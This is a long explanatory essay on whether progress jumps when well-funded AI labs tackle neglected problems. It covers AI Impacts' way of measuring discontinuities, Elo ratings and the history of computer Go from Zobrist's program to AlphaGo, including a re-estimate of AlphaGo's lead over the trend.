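# When large AI labs took up neglected problems: Go, protein structure, poker and StarCraft

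## What counts as a jump and what counts as neglect

Between 2015 and 2020, computer programs reached professional strength at several games where decades of effort had fallen short, and made large gains on an old problem in biology. DeepMind, a London laboratory owned by Google, built AlphaGo, which beat a professional player of the board game Go in 2015. Its AlphaFold systems came first in the 2018 and 2020 rounds of CASP, a contest to predict the shapes of proteins, and its AlphaStar reached the top league of the video game StarCraft II in 2019. OpenAI, a San Francisco laboratory, beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 in 2019. In poker, however, university groups reached professional strength first.

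Does progress jump when a rich lab takes up an old problem, and would it jump again if someone with money took up problems that get little attention today? This matters for AI safety because abrupt progress is more likely to catch people unprepared and to shift power suddenly. The answer depends a good deal on what counts as a jump and what counts as neglect.

### Counting in years

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a study by a group that looks to the history of technology for evidence about AI, measures a jump by how many years early the progress arrived. Suppose the best machine of five years ago scored 600 units, and scores had been rising by two units a year. A new machine now scores 800. At the old rate those 200 units would have taken 100 years. They took five, so the jump is 95 years. As a formula:

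jump = (new score − last score) ÷ past yearly gain − years since the last score

AI Impacts calls a jump of 10 to 100 years moderate and anything above that large.

Most of the difficulty is in working out the "past yearly gain". AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* requires at least two earlier data points. A researcher then decides which stretch of the record to treat as the trend, and whether it runs in a straight line or grows by a steady percentage. This hardly matters in the example, where the jump would shrink from 95 years to about 81 if the 600 units had been growing by a third of a per cent a year.

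With real data, the choice of trend can greatly change how large a jump appears. The steamship Great Eastern, launched in 1858, weighed about five times as much as any ship before it. Measured against a linear or exponential trend in the size of British warships, it was some 400 years early. But the growth of those warships was closer to a hyperbola, a curve that rises towards infinity at a fixed date, and against that curve the Great Eastern was only 11 or 13 years early.

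The choice of metric can make a jump disappear. In 1858, the first telegraph cable across the Atlantic carried a 98-word message in 16 hours, when the fastest ships took more than a week. For a 140-character message, AI Impacts puts the cable 2,085 years ahead of the trend. But *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) points out that the cable was so slow that a text of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship. Similarly, nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in energy released per unit of weight, but not clearly ahead in energy per dollar.

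The size of a jump is hard to measure when the record before it is short. AlexNet, the image-recognition program that set off much of the later enthusiasm for neural networks, mislabelled 16.4% of the pictures in a 2012 contest that had run only twice before, and every earlier entrant had mislabelled at least a quarter. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* finds a jump of three years if one plots the raw error rate, four with its logarithm and six with its reciprocal, and two years of earlier data give no reason to prefer one plot over another. Noise also makes jumps hard to measure, so AI Impacts calls a jump "robust" only if a researcher judges it to be a clear break from a clear trend. Of the 88 jumps it counted, only 20 qualified.

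The formula works worst on neglected problems. When the best score has barely moved for years, the past yearly gain is close to zero, and dividing by it makes even a modest improvement count as centuries of progress. But if nobody publishes a result for a hundred years and the next one falls on the old trend, the jump is zero, however sudden it felt. A problem that nobody has attempted has no trend to measure a jump against, so AI Impacts sets aside cases that start from nothing.

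### Elo, the scale for games

Many of the cases that follow are games, where strength is usually measured by Elo rating. Only the difference between two players' ratings is meaningful, and it predicts how they will share the points scored in their games. If one player is rated D points higher, the expected ratio is 10 to the power (D ÷ 400) to 1. For a program rated 200 points above its opponent, the ratio is 10 to the power ½, or about 3.16 to 1, so it should expect about 76% of the points scored. A 100-point rating lead gives 64%, and a 400-point lead gives 91%.

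Elo ratings also show why the trend curve has to suit the scale. Princeton CITP, a university centre for technology policy, observes that exponentiating any steadily rising score makes it rise exponentially, and taking logarithms reverses this. Chess programs have historically gained about 50 Elo points a year. If a new program appeared a year after the last record and beat it by 500 points, a straight trend line on the Elo scale would give ten years of progress in one, a jump of nine years. Measured by the strengths underlying the ratings, the new program would be almost 18 times as strong as the old one, and a straight line through the previous year's gain would give a jump of about 66 years. An exponential curve through the same strengths would again give nine.

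There is a decent case for preferring Elo for games, because being good at a game is more or less the same as winning it. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay on measuring AI, accepts this reasoning for games but argues that it fails nearly everywhere else, because a higher score on a mathematics test, for example, is evidence of more ability but not of how much more. Even Elo has a ceiling, since nobody can play better than perfectly. The other relevant scales are GDT_TS, which grades a predicted protein structure from 0 to 100, and thousandths of a big blind per hand (mbb per hand), which measures poker winnings.

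### A step up or a steeper slope

After a jump, progress can continue at its old rate or change pace for good. High-temperature superconductors, which carry current without resistance at milder temperatures than other superconductors, had both a jump and a change of rate. One discovery in 1987 equalled 140 years of progress at the earlier rate, and the record temperature, which had been rising by 0.41 degrees a year, began to rise by 5.7. Land speed records changed rate with hardly any jump. Around the arrival of jet-propelled cars, yearly gains went from 1.8 miles per hour to 164, but new records came so close together that none was ten years ahead of the trend across all records.

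Jumps tend to coincide with sharp changes in the pace of progress. Grace counted 15 technological trends with such a change, and in 14 of them at least one change coincided with a jump. She calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a jump is a reason to expect more fast progress, and a laboratory's first result on a problem may be less informative than its second and third. AI Impacts does not treat a faster pace as the new trend until the third data point.

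Recent AI data show how hard it is to tell a one-off jump from a faster trend while events are under way. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of progress. On three of them, the best fit combined a one-off jump with a trend two to three times steeper, both starting with "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The fourth showed no sign of a break, but it covered only about a year of models from before reasoning models, too little to detect a break reliably. *TasteVal* (2026), which compares AI systems' judgment about experiments with that of human experts, tried every model's release date as a possible break and fitted separate lines before and after each. One of its measures doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and every three months since, though the data are consistent with a recent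 doubling time anywhere from 1.7 to 5 months.

### Three meanings of neglect

People call a problem neglected when few researchers work on it, when those who do have little computing power, or when no well-funded group has taken it up. These conditions are easy to confuse because they often occur together, but a problem can meet one without meeting the others.

Atari video games, a standard test for learning programs in the 2010s, were neglected only in computing power. Many researchers and rich laboratories worked on them, but most experiments ran on modest hardware. Brundage (2018) reports in *Review of my 2017 Forecasts*, an audit of his own predictions about AI, that the best median score across games rose from about 150 in 2016 to 434 at the end of 2017, on a scale where 0 is random play and 100 is the level of a professional game tester. The program that scored 434 used far more computing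 power than its predecessors. Among programs with resources similar to those predecessors, the best score he knew of was 223. Marc Bellemare, an Atari specialist whom he consulted, thought the comparison between 150 and 434 was "more measuring the availability of resources to AI researchers" than progress in the technology.

Before AlphaGo, Go had few people and little hardware devoted to it, although a well-funded company, Facebook, was already working on it. In an earlier essay, from February 2016, Brundage put AlphaGo's team at 15 to 20 people, against one or two on Facebook's program. The largest version of AlphaGo ran on 280 graphics processors, the chips best suited to neural networks, while Facebook's largest used 64 and Crazy Stone, long one of the strongest Go programs, used none. By contrast, many university groups had worked on protein structure prediction for decades, but they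 lacked an AI laboratory's budget.

The Atlantic telegraph is a clear example of a problem neglected for lack of money. The 1858 cable worked for about a month before failing, and it took eight years to get another one working. Grace attributes most of the delay to lack of support, and it ended largely because one businessman, Cyrus Field, kept raising funds and forming companies. By AI Impacts' count, the second cable was another jump of more than a thousand years.

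Jumps can also occur in a quantity that nobody was trying to improve. In 1918 the German army's Paris Gun fired shells some 25 miles into the air, when the previous record was around one mile. Perhaps such a gun had been feasible for years and no one had wanted it, since it was of little military use, in which case the jump was easy to make. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* raises the same doubt about AlphaZero, a later DeepMind program that learned several board games with one method. It says that whether AlphaZero counts as a jump in playing many games with a single system depends on whether anyone had put effort into that before. Grace leaves open whether jumps come more easily in trends that people don't care about.

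### What the programs are made of

Four techniques recur in the cases, and it helps to know roughly what each one does with a larger budget.

A neural network is a program made of layers of simple arithmetic units, joined by connections that each have an adjustable number called a weight. Programmers don't write its rules by hand. Instead, training adjusts the weights to reduce the difference between the network's output and the desired output over many examples. In Go, a network might take a board position and produce a probability for each possible move, or a single number estimating who is likely to win.

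Reinforcement learning replaces the worked examples with rewards. The program acts and receives a score, such as a win or a loss, and training makes the choices that led to good scores more likely. Since the reward may come hundreds of moves after the choice that earned it, training usually takes a huge number of attempts.

Tree search picks a move by exploring the opponent's possible replies, the replies to those, and so on. There are soon too many possibilities to follow to the end, so the program stops partway and scores the positions it has reached. It can play better by running on faster computers, which let it search more positions, or by scoring the same number of positions more accurately.

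In self-play, a program trains on games against copies of itself, so its opponent improves as it does. The supply of games depends on computing power, which a rich laboratory can buy, rather than on how many games humans have recorded.

### Three explanations for a jump

When the best score jumps after a laboratory takes up a problem, the laboratory may have brought more computing power and staff, had a new idea, or applied ideas the field already had, which somebody else would probably have done before long. Its researchers are hard to replace only if the jump came from a new idea. The jump suggests that money alone would do the same elsewhere only if it came from the extra resources.

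The argument that resources explain a jump starts with how fast those resources grew. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* found that the computing power behind the largest training runs rose about tenfold a year, mainly because researchers kept finding ways to use more chips at once and were willing to pay for them. In games, though, spending more on hardware has diminishing returns. *Performance Trends in AI (2017)* notes that exponential growth in AlphaGo's hardware produced only roughly linear growth in its Elo rating, or less. On that pattern, increasing the hardware a hundredfold would raise the rating about twice as much as increasing it tenfold. If resources explain a jump, most of it should disappear when the newcomer and its rivals run on equal machines.

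One can estimate from older records how much progress came from hardware and how much from software. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks (2020)* describes a 2013 study that did this for chess and Go by working out how many Elo points each doubling of hardware brings and crediting the rest of the improvement to software. Across those games and several other computing problems, gains from better algorithms were between half as large and as large as gains from hardware, and they arrived in small steps. Some contribution from new ideas is therefore normal, but a large one arriving all at once would be unusual. Brundage (2015), in *Modeling Progress in AI*, argued for separating hardware and software in this way and for counting human effort separately too. Human effort is hard to account for, because comparing systems on equal hardware doesn't correct for a dozen extra experts,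 who may be the reason the new ideas were found.

Sometimes a jump can't be explained by a new discovery or by heavy spending alone. The atomic bomb required both a newly discovered physical process and the Manhattan Project, which cost around $23 billion in 2018 dollars.

AlphaGo poses the problem in a milder form. One expert quoted in Future of Life Institute's *Are Humans Dethroned in Go?* (2016) called it the "first clear hybrid of deep learning with an algorithmic search method". Deep learning trains neural networks with many layers. Researchers knew both techniques well, but the hybrid was still a new idea if combining them was the hard part. However, Brundage points out that Facebook's program and an experimental version of Zen, another leading Go program, had both climbed the rankings in the preceding months. Neural networks helped Facebook's program, and reportedly Zen as well. It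 seems more likely that the ideas were already in the field and that DeepMind got further with them than anyone else.

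## Go from the first programs to AlphaGo

When AlphaGo beat a professional player in October 2015, people had been writing Go programs for almost half a century. Those programs were weak until 2006, when a new search method led to about five years of fast progress. The best programs then improved slowly until 2015, when neural networks sped up progress again at DeepMind, Facebook and elsewhere.

### Why chess methods failed

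In Go, two players take turns placing stones on the crossings of a 19-by-19 grid. The stones never move, but a player can capture a connected group by filling every empty point next to it. Whoever controls more territory at the end wins. Amateur ranks run from 30 kyu for a beginner up to 1 kyu, then from 1 dan up to 7 dan. Professionals have their own scale, from 1 to 9 dan. A weaker player can start with extra stones on the board as a handicap, about one for each amateur rank between the players.

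IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997 with tree search. This kind of program uses a formula called an evaluation function to score the positions it reaches, then works backwards, assuming each player picks their best move.

Both searching and scoring are hard in Go. *The Grand Challenge of Computer Go*, a 2012 survey of the field, reports about 200 possible moves per turn in Go and 37 in chess. Looking four moves ahead therefore means checking about 1.6 billion sequences in Go and 1.9 million in chess. Go games are also longer, at around 300 turns compared with 57 in chess.

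Scoring the positions was the worse problem. A chess program can estimate fairly well who is ahead by adding up the values of the pieces. In Go all stones are alike, and a player with less territory may have the better position. A stone can also turn out to matter hundreds of moves after it is played. Programmers' best formulas scored positions about as accurately as a beginner would, so a deeper search mostly produced more misjudged positions.

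### Hand-written rules, 1968 to 2006

Albert Zobrist wrote the first Go program in 1968, during his doctoral work at the University of Wisconsin. It estimated territory by treating each stone as a source of influence over the points around it. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, gives no estimate of how well it played, but reports that programs were better than a human beginner by 1987 at the latest. Records of how well early programs played are poor because the programs rarely entered human tournaments and so had no ratings.

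For the next few decades, programmers mostly tried to write down what good players know. They gave their programs libraries of common stone patterns, rules of thumb, and small local searches to determine whether a particular group would live or die. The programs handled many specific situations well but played poorly across the whole board. In 1994 Go Intellect, the winner of that year's computer championship, lost all three of its games against young players despite a 15-stone head start.

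By 1997 the leading program was Handtalk. It played three Taiwanese trainee professionals with an 11-stone handicap and won two of the games. Computer-go.info's chart of public matches between people and programs, *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*, puts Handtalk at about 6 kyu, a middling amateur level, based on that result. But a year later strong players were beating programs while giving them 25 to 30 stones, a handicap almost unheard of between humans. The gap probably arose because players could learn and exploit the programs' weaknesses, so a program's level depended on how well its opponent knew it.

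According to computer-go.info, faster processors did little for Go programs from about 2000 to 2006, although chess programs could use the extra speed to search deeper. A rich laboratory that bought a thousand processors for Go in 2003 would probably have gained little.

### Monte Carlo tree search

In 2006 Rémi Coulom, a French computer scientist, described a method he called Monte Carlo tree search. It gets around the lack of an evaluation function by playing games out to the end, where counting the score is easy. From a given position, the program plays many quick games against itself, with partly random moves, and records how often each side wins. A position from which a player wins 60% of these games is probably better for that player than one from which they win 40%, even though both sides are playing badly.

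Random games alone make a weak player, because a move may look good only when the opponent misses the obvious reply. The tree search corrects for this by spending more of the games on the moves that matter. It repeats four steps until time runs out:

1. Starting from the current position, follow the most promising moves through the tree of positions explored so far.
2. On reaching the edge of the tree, play the rest of the game quickly with a simple, partly random rule. This is called a rollout.
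3. Record the win or loss at every position passed on the way.
4. Add the first new position to the tree.

As the counts build up, the program increasingly follows each side's better moves, so the win rates come to reflect stronger play.

The hard part is deciding which move is "most promising", since a good move can lose its first few rollouts by bad luck. Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári proposed a rule in 2006, known as UCT, that gives extra credit to moves the program has rarely tried:

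score of a move = W ÷ n + C × √(ln N ÷ n)

Here n is the number of times the program has tried the move, W is how many of those tries it won, N is the total number of simulations from the position, and C is a constant that the programmer sets. Suppose that after 100 simulations one move has won 33 of 60 tries and another has won 5 of 10. With C at 1, the first scores 0.83 and the second 1.18, so the program tries the second move again, although its win rate is lower. With C at 0.1, the scores are 0.578 and 0.568, so the program tries the first move. With a large enough C and enough simulations, the method will find the best move, but that can take a very long time.

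Unlike the older ones, these programs could make good use of more hardware, since many processors can run rollouts at once. Go programs rose from weak kyu ranks in 2006 to strong amateur dan ranks by the 2012 survey. On a small 9-by-9 board they reached professional level.

### Was 2012 to 2015 a plateau?

Handicap games allow a rough comparison of programs from different years. computer-go.info treats a 9-dan professional as equal to a 9-dan amateur, counts each professional grade as a third of a stone, and values a handicap of n stones at n − ½. By this conversion, a program that beats a 9-dan professional with four stones plays at 5 or 6 dan amateur. The table applies the conversion to some of the best-known results.

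| Date | Program | Opponent | Handicap stones | Level implied by a win |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | Handtalk | Three trainee professionals | 11 | About 6 kyu |
| 2010 | MogoTW | Catalin Taranu, professional 5 dan | 7 | About 1 dan |
| 2012 | Zen | Takemiya Masaki, professional 9 dan | 4 | 5 to 6 dan |
| 2013 | Crazy Stone | Yoshio Ishida, professional 9 dan | 4 | 5 to 6 dan |
| October 2015 | AlphaGo | Fan Hui, professional 2 dan | 0 | 7 dan or more |
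| March 2016 | AlphaGo | Lee Sedol, professional 9 dan | 0 | 9 dan or more |
| March 2016 | Zen | Kobayashi Koichi, professional 9 dan | 3 | 6 to 7 dan |

One or two games are weak evidence of strength, but ranks on KGS, an online Go server where programs play against people, show a similar slowdown. Zen reached 5 dan there in 2011. Crazy Stone, Coulom's program, held 5 dan in January 2012 and 6 dan in March 2014. The top rank therefore rose by one in about three years, after rising from weak kyu ranks to 5 dan in the previous five years.

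*Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026), a textbook on game-playing programs, describes play in the years before AlphaGo as stagnant. This slightly overstates the case for 2012 to 2014, when programs still made some progress. In 2014, Crazy Stone won the first game of a no-handicap match against Franz-Jozef Dickhut, a 6-dan amateur, but lost the match. Progress was slow enough to call the period a plateau, but it was short and was ending before the public heard of AlphaGo. In January 2016, an experimental version of Zen briefly held a rank of 7 dan on the KGS Go server.

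### Who was working on Go

A few amateurs wrote the early programs. From about 1990 more people worked on them full-time, and teams gradually became more common, but the leading programs of the early 2010s were still small projects. Coulom taught at a university in Lille. Yoji Ojima, a Japanese programmer, wrote Zen.

Their computers were modest as well. When Zen reached 5 dan in 2011, it ran on a cluster with 26 processor cores, and at one event in November 2014 the programs ran on two-core laptops. By then, an individual could rent a thousand processors for a couple of hours. Go was short of people and money throughout, but the shortage of computing power only began to matter after 2006.

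DeepMind had both money and expertise in computer Go. Google bought it in 2014, for a reported price of more than $500 million according to course notes from the University of Alberta. Two of the main people behind AlphaGo came from computer Go research. David Silver, who joined full-time in 2013, had helped to develop the search methods in MoGo, one of the first strong Monte Carlo programs. Aja Huang was a 6-dan amateur, and Coulom had been one of his research supervisors. At DeepMind, these specialists from a field of small projects had a large budget, so it is hard to credit either the money or the expertise alone for what followed.

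### Networks that predict expert moves

A Monte Carlo program spends most of its computation on moves that a strong player would dismiss at a glance. Programmers had long tried to give programs some of that judgment by training them to predict the next move in games between humans. Crazy Stone did this by matching patterns of stones and was right about 35% of the time. A small neural network did about as well in 2008.

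Larger networks did far better. In December 2014 two groups independently published results from deep convolutional networks, the type behind AlexNet, which apply the same small pattern detectors across a whole image or, here, a Go board. In *Teaching Deep Convolutional Neural Networks to Play Go*, Clark and Storkey (2014) of the University of Edinburgh reported correctly predicting 44.4% of moves in one collection of games and 41.1% in another.

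The other group came from DeepMind, Google Brain and the University of Toronto, and included Silver and Huang. In *Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Maddison, Huang and colleagues (2014) trained a 12-layer network on 160,000 games from KGS, using 50 graphics processors in parallel. The network predicted 55% of moves. Huang predicted 52% on a random sample of the same positions, with a margin of error of about six points.

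The networks could also play by choosing the move they rated most likely. The Edinburgh network won 86% of games against GNU Go, a long-established program built on hand-written rules, and the 12-layer network won 97%. Size made a great difference, as a three-layer network that predicted 37.5% of moves won only 3.4% of games against GNU Go.

Strong Monte Carlo programs could still beat the networks. Pachi, a leading free program, won about half its games against the 12-layer network when it ran 10,000 rollouts per move, and 89% when it ran 100,000. The network was good at shape and general direction, but it could miss the one or two critical moves in a fight. Maddison and colleagues therefore combined it with tree search, and the combination beat the network alone in 87% of games. Connecting the two was difficult because the network took 0.15 seconds to assess 128 positions, while the search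 ran about 47,000 rollouts a second. Their program kept searching while the network worked, and added the network's suggestions when they arrived.

By the end of 2014, DeepMind researchers had published the pairing of neural networks with tree search, more than a year before the company announced AlphaGo. The Edinburgh result shows that at least the neural network half of the idea did not depend on them.

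### Darkforest

Facebook began work on its Go program, Darkforest, in May 2015. Two researchers, Yuandong Tian and Yan Zhu, did most of the work (*FML-based Prediction Agent and Its Application to Game of Go*, 2017). They trained each network for about two weeks on a single machine with four graphics processors (Tian and Zhu, *Better Computer Go Player with Neural Network and Long-term Prediction*, 2015).

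Their main change was to train the network to predict the next three moves instead of one, so that it had to learn something about each player's plan. This and other training adjustments raised next-move accuracy only slightly, from 55.2% for the earlier 12-layer network to about 57%, but they improved play much more. Without search, their best network held a rank of 3 dan on KGS and won 72.6% of games against Pachi at 100,000 rollouts, compared with 11% for the earlier network.

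With tree search added, Darkforest reached a stable 5 dan, level with Zen and Crazy Stone. In January 2016 it came third in a KGS tournament. Two people with four processors had caught up with the best Go programs in well under a year, which suggests that progress would have been quick in 2016 even without DeepMind. But Darkforest was not close to beating a professional.

### How AlphaGo worked

Silver, Huang and their colleagues described AlphaGo in the journal *Nature* in January 2016. According to Plaat, DeepMind improved existing methods and made them work together, without any single new technology. The design has two kinds of network, one to suggest moves and one to judge positions, and a tree search that uses both.

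DeepMind first trained a policy network, which gives a probability for each possible move. It had 13 layers and learned from 28 million positions in games people played online. After three weeks of training, it predicted 57% of moves, about the same as Darkforest. DeepMind also trained a much cruder version for use in rollouts. It predicted only 24% of moves but took two millionths of a second per move, making it 1,500 times faster than the full network.

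Next, a copy of the policy network improved through self-play, with a win as the reward. It played against a pool of its earlier versions, because training against a single opponent could have taught it tricks that worked only on that opponent. This stage took one day and 1.28 million games, played in 10,000 batches of 128. Without using any search, the improved network won 85% of its games against Pachi.

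DeepMind's lead over the competition was smaller than that figure makes it look. Facebook's network had won 72.6% of its games against the same program. If the settings were comparable, the two results differ by about 130 Elo points, which would give DeepMind's network roughly two wins in three against Facebook's.

The third step produced a good evaluation function, which Go programs had always lacked. DeepMind trained a value network to estimate the winner from a given position, using 30 million positions from self-play. Each came from a different game, because consecutive positions in one game differ by a single stone and share the same result, so the network could have memorised games instead of learning to judge positions. Training took a week on 50 graphics processors. Darkforest had no such network and still relied on rollouts to estimate who was winning.

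Finally, a version of Monte Carlo tree search brought the networks together. At each position in the tree, AlphaGo follows the move with the highest score under this formula:

score of a move = Q + 5 × P × √N ÷ (1 + n)

Q is the average result of the simulations that went through the move, P is the probability that the policy network gives the move, N is the number of simulations from the position, and n is the number of those that tried the move. The second part is a bonus for exploring, as in UCT, but it now also depends on P.

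Suppose there have been 100 simulations. An untried move to which the policy network gives a 20% chance has a bonus of 10, so the search will try it soon. Once 49 of the 100 simulations have gone through it, its bonus is down to 0.2, and its score depends mostly on its results. An untried move with a 0.1% chance has a bonus of only 0.05, too small to compete with moves that are winning half their games. If it were still untried after 10,000 simulations, its bonus would be 0.5, so it isn't ruled out permanently. The search therefore concentrates on a handful of plausible moves but has some protection against missing good moves that the network underrates.

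When a simulation reaches a new position, the value network evaluates it and the crude policy plays a rollout to the end of the game. AlphaGo averages the network's estimate with the rollout's result and passes the average back up the tree. When time runs out, it plays the move that the search has tried most often.

AlphaGo's search used the policy network trained only on human games, although the version improved by self-play was the stronger player. According to DeepMind, the human-trained network spread its probability over a wider range of good moves, which gave the search more options to explore, while the improved one concentrated on a single move. Plaat still finds the choice surprising and thinks the reasons need more study. Self-play did contribute to the finished program, because the value network learned from self-play games.

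DeepMind tested AlphaGo with parts of the program switched off and found that the policy network, the value network and the rollouts each made it stronger. Tuning the settings also helped. *Bayesian Optimization in AlphaGo* (2018) describes two rounds of automatic tuning before the match with Lee Sedol. One added 94 Elo points and the other 103. As the design improved, the tuning gave more weight to the value network and less to rollouts.

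### The matches

AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other programs, including Crazy Stone, Zen and Pachi. When it gave its opponents four stones, it still won more than three-quarters of its games. Even on a single machine, it used 48 processors and eight graphics processors, more than most Go programs had. The test also excluded the newest competitors, Darkforest and the version of Zen with neural networks. The results are therefore better evidence of AlphaGo's lead over the previous generation of programs than of its lead over rivals who were adopting the same methods.

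In October 2015 DeepMind invited Fan Hui, the European champion and a professional 2 dan, to a private match in London. AlphaGo won all five formal games, the first by two and a half points and the rest when Fan resigned. No program had beaten a professional on a full board without a handicap before. The match version ran on 1,202 processors and 176 graphics processors, which made it roughly 200 Elo points stronger than the single-machine version. Fan won two of five informal games played with less time per move. He was some way below the best players in the world, and Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players of the previous decade, was confident that he could beat the program.

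Lee played AlphaGo in Seoul in March 2016. By then DeepMind had improved both main networks and moved the program to 48 chips that Google had designed for neural networks. AlphaGo won the first three games. Its 37th move in the second game surprised the commentators and later became famous. Lee won the fourth game after a brilliant 78th move. AlphaGo won the fifth game and took the match 4–1.

Two different programs produced these results. The *Nature* paper describes the one that beat Fan, and Plaat rates that version at about professional 5 dan and its successor at 9 dan. DeepMind had gone from beating a lesser professional to beating one of the best in five months, and much of AlphaGo's lead over other programs came from the work done in those months.

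### What people had expected

After the match with Fan, many reports said that experts had thought such a result was at least ten years away. Some experts had made similar predictions. Coulom, who knew as much about Go programs as almost anyone, had suggested about a decade in *Wired* magazine in 2014. Plaat, who had worked on game-playing programs since his doctorate, also recalls that experts in the field expected to wait ten years or more for master-level play.

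Others expected it sooner. Hiroshi Yamashita extrapolated the trend in program strength as it stood in 2011 and predicted that programs would overtake the best humans in four years. In early 2015 Brundage asked Michael Bowling, whose group had just solved a two-player form of poker, how long superhuman Go would take. Bowling said five years at most. Alex Champandard, who attended a meeting of game AI specialists around the same time, said those present generally agreed that a concerted effort by Google or another large company could speed up progress.

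Nobody had surveyed the field properly, so we cannot say which view was more common. Yamashita's forecast was off by only a year, but he was somewhat lucky. He fitted his trend line to the years of rapid improvement after 2006, and the same method would have given a later date at the start of 2015. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) recorded small, steady gains, which also gave no reason to expect a sudden leap in Go.

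Coulom's estimate of ten years looks more reasonable if he assumed that Go would remain a field of small projects. Crazy Stone had taken about two years to gain one rank, and it was roughly three ranks below the top professionals. At that pace it would have needed six or seven years to reach them, perhaps longer if the last ranks were the hardest. The specialists at Champandard's meeting had considered what would happen if a large company made a serious attempt. DeepMind already employed Silver and Huang by then, and its first paper on Go had come out in December 2014.

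## How far AlphaGo ran ahead of the trend

At Crazy Stone's rate of improvement, programs would have reached the level of the best professionals in the early 2020s. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in March 2016. By October 2017 DeepMind had a successor, AlphaGo Zero, rated about 1,450 points above the version that beat Lee. The size of the jump therefore depends on which version of AlphaGo one measures, as well as on the trend.

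### Christiano's estimate

In September 2021, during a written debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky about whether AI advances in jumps, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano estimated how far DeepMind's Go programs were ahead of the trend. Citing Grace's 2013 study, he assumed that programs had improved by about one handicap stone a year since 1980. The best programs in 2012 played at 4 or 5 dan. According to DeepMind's figures, the AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui was four or five stones stronger than those programs, which was roughly on trend, and DeepMind's best later program was about eight stones stronger again. That put DeepMind seven to ten stones ahead of the trend, and Christiano thought extra computing power explained about three of them. He settled on a lead of five years because he suspected that DeepMind's ratings exaggerated the margin.

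After Yudkowsky questioned the use of stones, Christiano redid the sum in Elo points:

1. Programs had been gaining about 200 points a year.
2. DeepMind's best program was about 3,200 points above "the 2012 system", which is 16 years of progress.
3. About five years had passed, so it was 11 years ahead.
4. Extra hardware during play explained at least two of those years, and ratings based on self-play run too high at the top of the scale. That left seven to nine.

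He then raised his best guess to about ten years, without showing the arithmetic, and accepted that this was a lot more than five.

The chart Christiano cited comes from *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, and shows AlphaGo Zero, which he called AlphaZero. The chart gives AlphaGo Zero 5,185 points and Crazy Stone 1,929, a difference of 3,256.

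He also misdated the starting point. The tournament results in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, by Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), show that the Crazy Stone on the chart is the 2015 release. Measured from 2015, AlphaGo Zero made 16 years of progress in about two and a half, a lead of 14 years. An actual 2012 program was about one rank weaker, or 230 points by DeepMind's conversion. Measured from there, AlphaGo Zero made 17 years of progress in just under six, a lead of 12 years. The second lead is smaller because Go programs fell behind the trend during the slow years before AlphaGo.

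The wrong date matters more for the version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui. Christiano placed it on the trend line, but it was about 1,200 points above a program from the same year, which amounts to six years of progress in less than one year.

| Program | Date | Elo rating | Gain | Years of progress at 200 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crazy Stone | 2015 | 1,929 | | |
| AlphaGo, against Fan Hui | October 2015 | 3,144 | 1,215 | 6.1 |
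| AlphaGo, against Lee Sedol | March 2016 | 3,739 | 595 | 3.0 |
| AlphaGo Master | January 2017 | 4,858 | 1,119 | 5.6 |
| AlphaGo Zero | October 2017 | 5,185 | 327 | 1.6 |

At the old pace of 200 points a year, no single row reaches the ten years of progress that AI Impacts requires for a moderate jump. The lead built up over four versions, and after the first one DeepMind's ratings rose by about 1,000 points a year, five times as fast as before.

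A gain of 200 points a year seems reasonable for the long run. GNU Go, which used the best methods from before Monte Carlo tree search, was rated 431. If it represents the state of the art in 2006, programs gained about 1,500 points over the next nine years, or 166 a year. But from 2011 to 2014 they gained only about one rank, or 77 points a year. At that rate, AlphaGo Zero was 40 years early, and even the version that beat Fan Hui was about 15 years early. Three slow years are a poor basis for a trend, so 12 to 14 years is the better starting estimate, before any allowance for hardware or inflated ratings.

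### Hardware and networks

Silver, Huang and their colleagues tested AlphaGo with parts removed, and the results show roughly where the first 1,200 points came from. Every version in this table except the last ran on a single machine.

| Version of AlphaGo | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Search with rollouts, no main networks | 1,457 |
| Policy network alone, no search | 1,517 |
| Search with value network only | 1,655 |
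| Search with value network and rollouts | 2,077 |
| Search with policy and value networks, no rollouts | 2,177 |
| Search with policy network and rollouts | 2,416 |
| Complete program | 2,890 |
| Complete program on many machines | 3,140 |

Without its two main networks, AlphaGo was more than 450 points weaker than Crazy Stone, so DeepMind's lead did not come from a better conventional program. Adding the policy network raised its rating to 2,416, which was 487 points above Crazy Stone. DeepMind researchers had published this design in December 2014, and Facebook also used it. The value network added 474 points, and spreading the program over many machines added 250. The published design put AlphaGo about two and a half years of progress ahead of Crazy Stone, the value network added about the same, and the extra machines added just over one year.

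The split depends somewhat on the order in which one adds the parts. The policy network added 959 points to a program without a value network and 813 to a program with one. Not every team would have gained 487 points from the published design, since Facebook's Darkforest only matched Zen and Crazy Stone.

With one graphics processor, AlphaGo's rating was 2,181. A second raised it to 2,738, perhaps because the two networks no longer had to share a chip. Going from two to 280, and adding many more ordinary processors, raised it by only another 430 points. Crazy Stone used no graphics processors, so the comparisons on nearly equal hardware are with AlphaGo on one, which led by about 250 points, or on two, which led by about 800. The larger figure seems fairer, because a second graphics processor was within an amateur's budget. On that basis, extra hardware during play explains about a third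 of the 280-processor version's lead over Crazy Stone.

Silver and colleagues trained AlphaGo's networks on 50 graphics processors for a total of 29 days, or 1,450 processor-days, not counting failed attempts or the work of generating the self-play games. Facebook's two researchers trained each of their networks in about 56 processor-days. Few of the small groups working on Go could have paid for DeepMind's training, even if they had thought of the value network.

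### AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo Zero learned without any human games. It started from random moves, and DeepMind gave it only the rules and the board's symmetries. A single network replaced AlphaGo's separate policy and value networks, and DeepMind dropped the rollouts.

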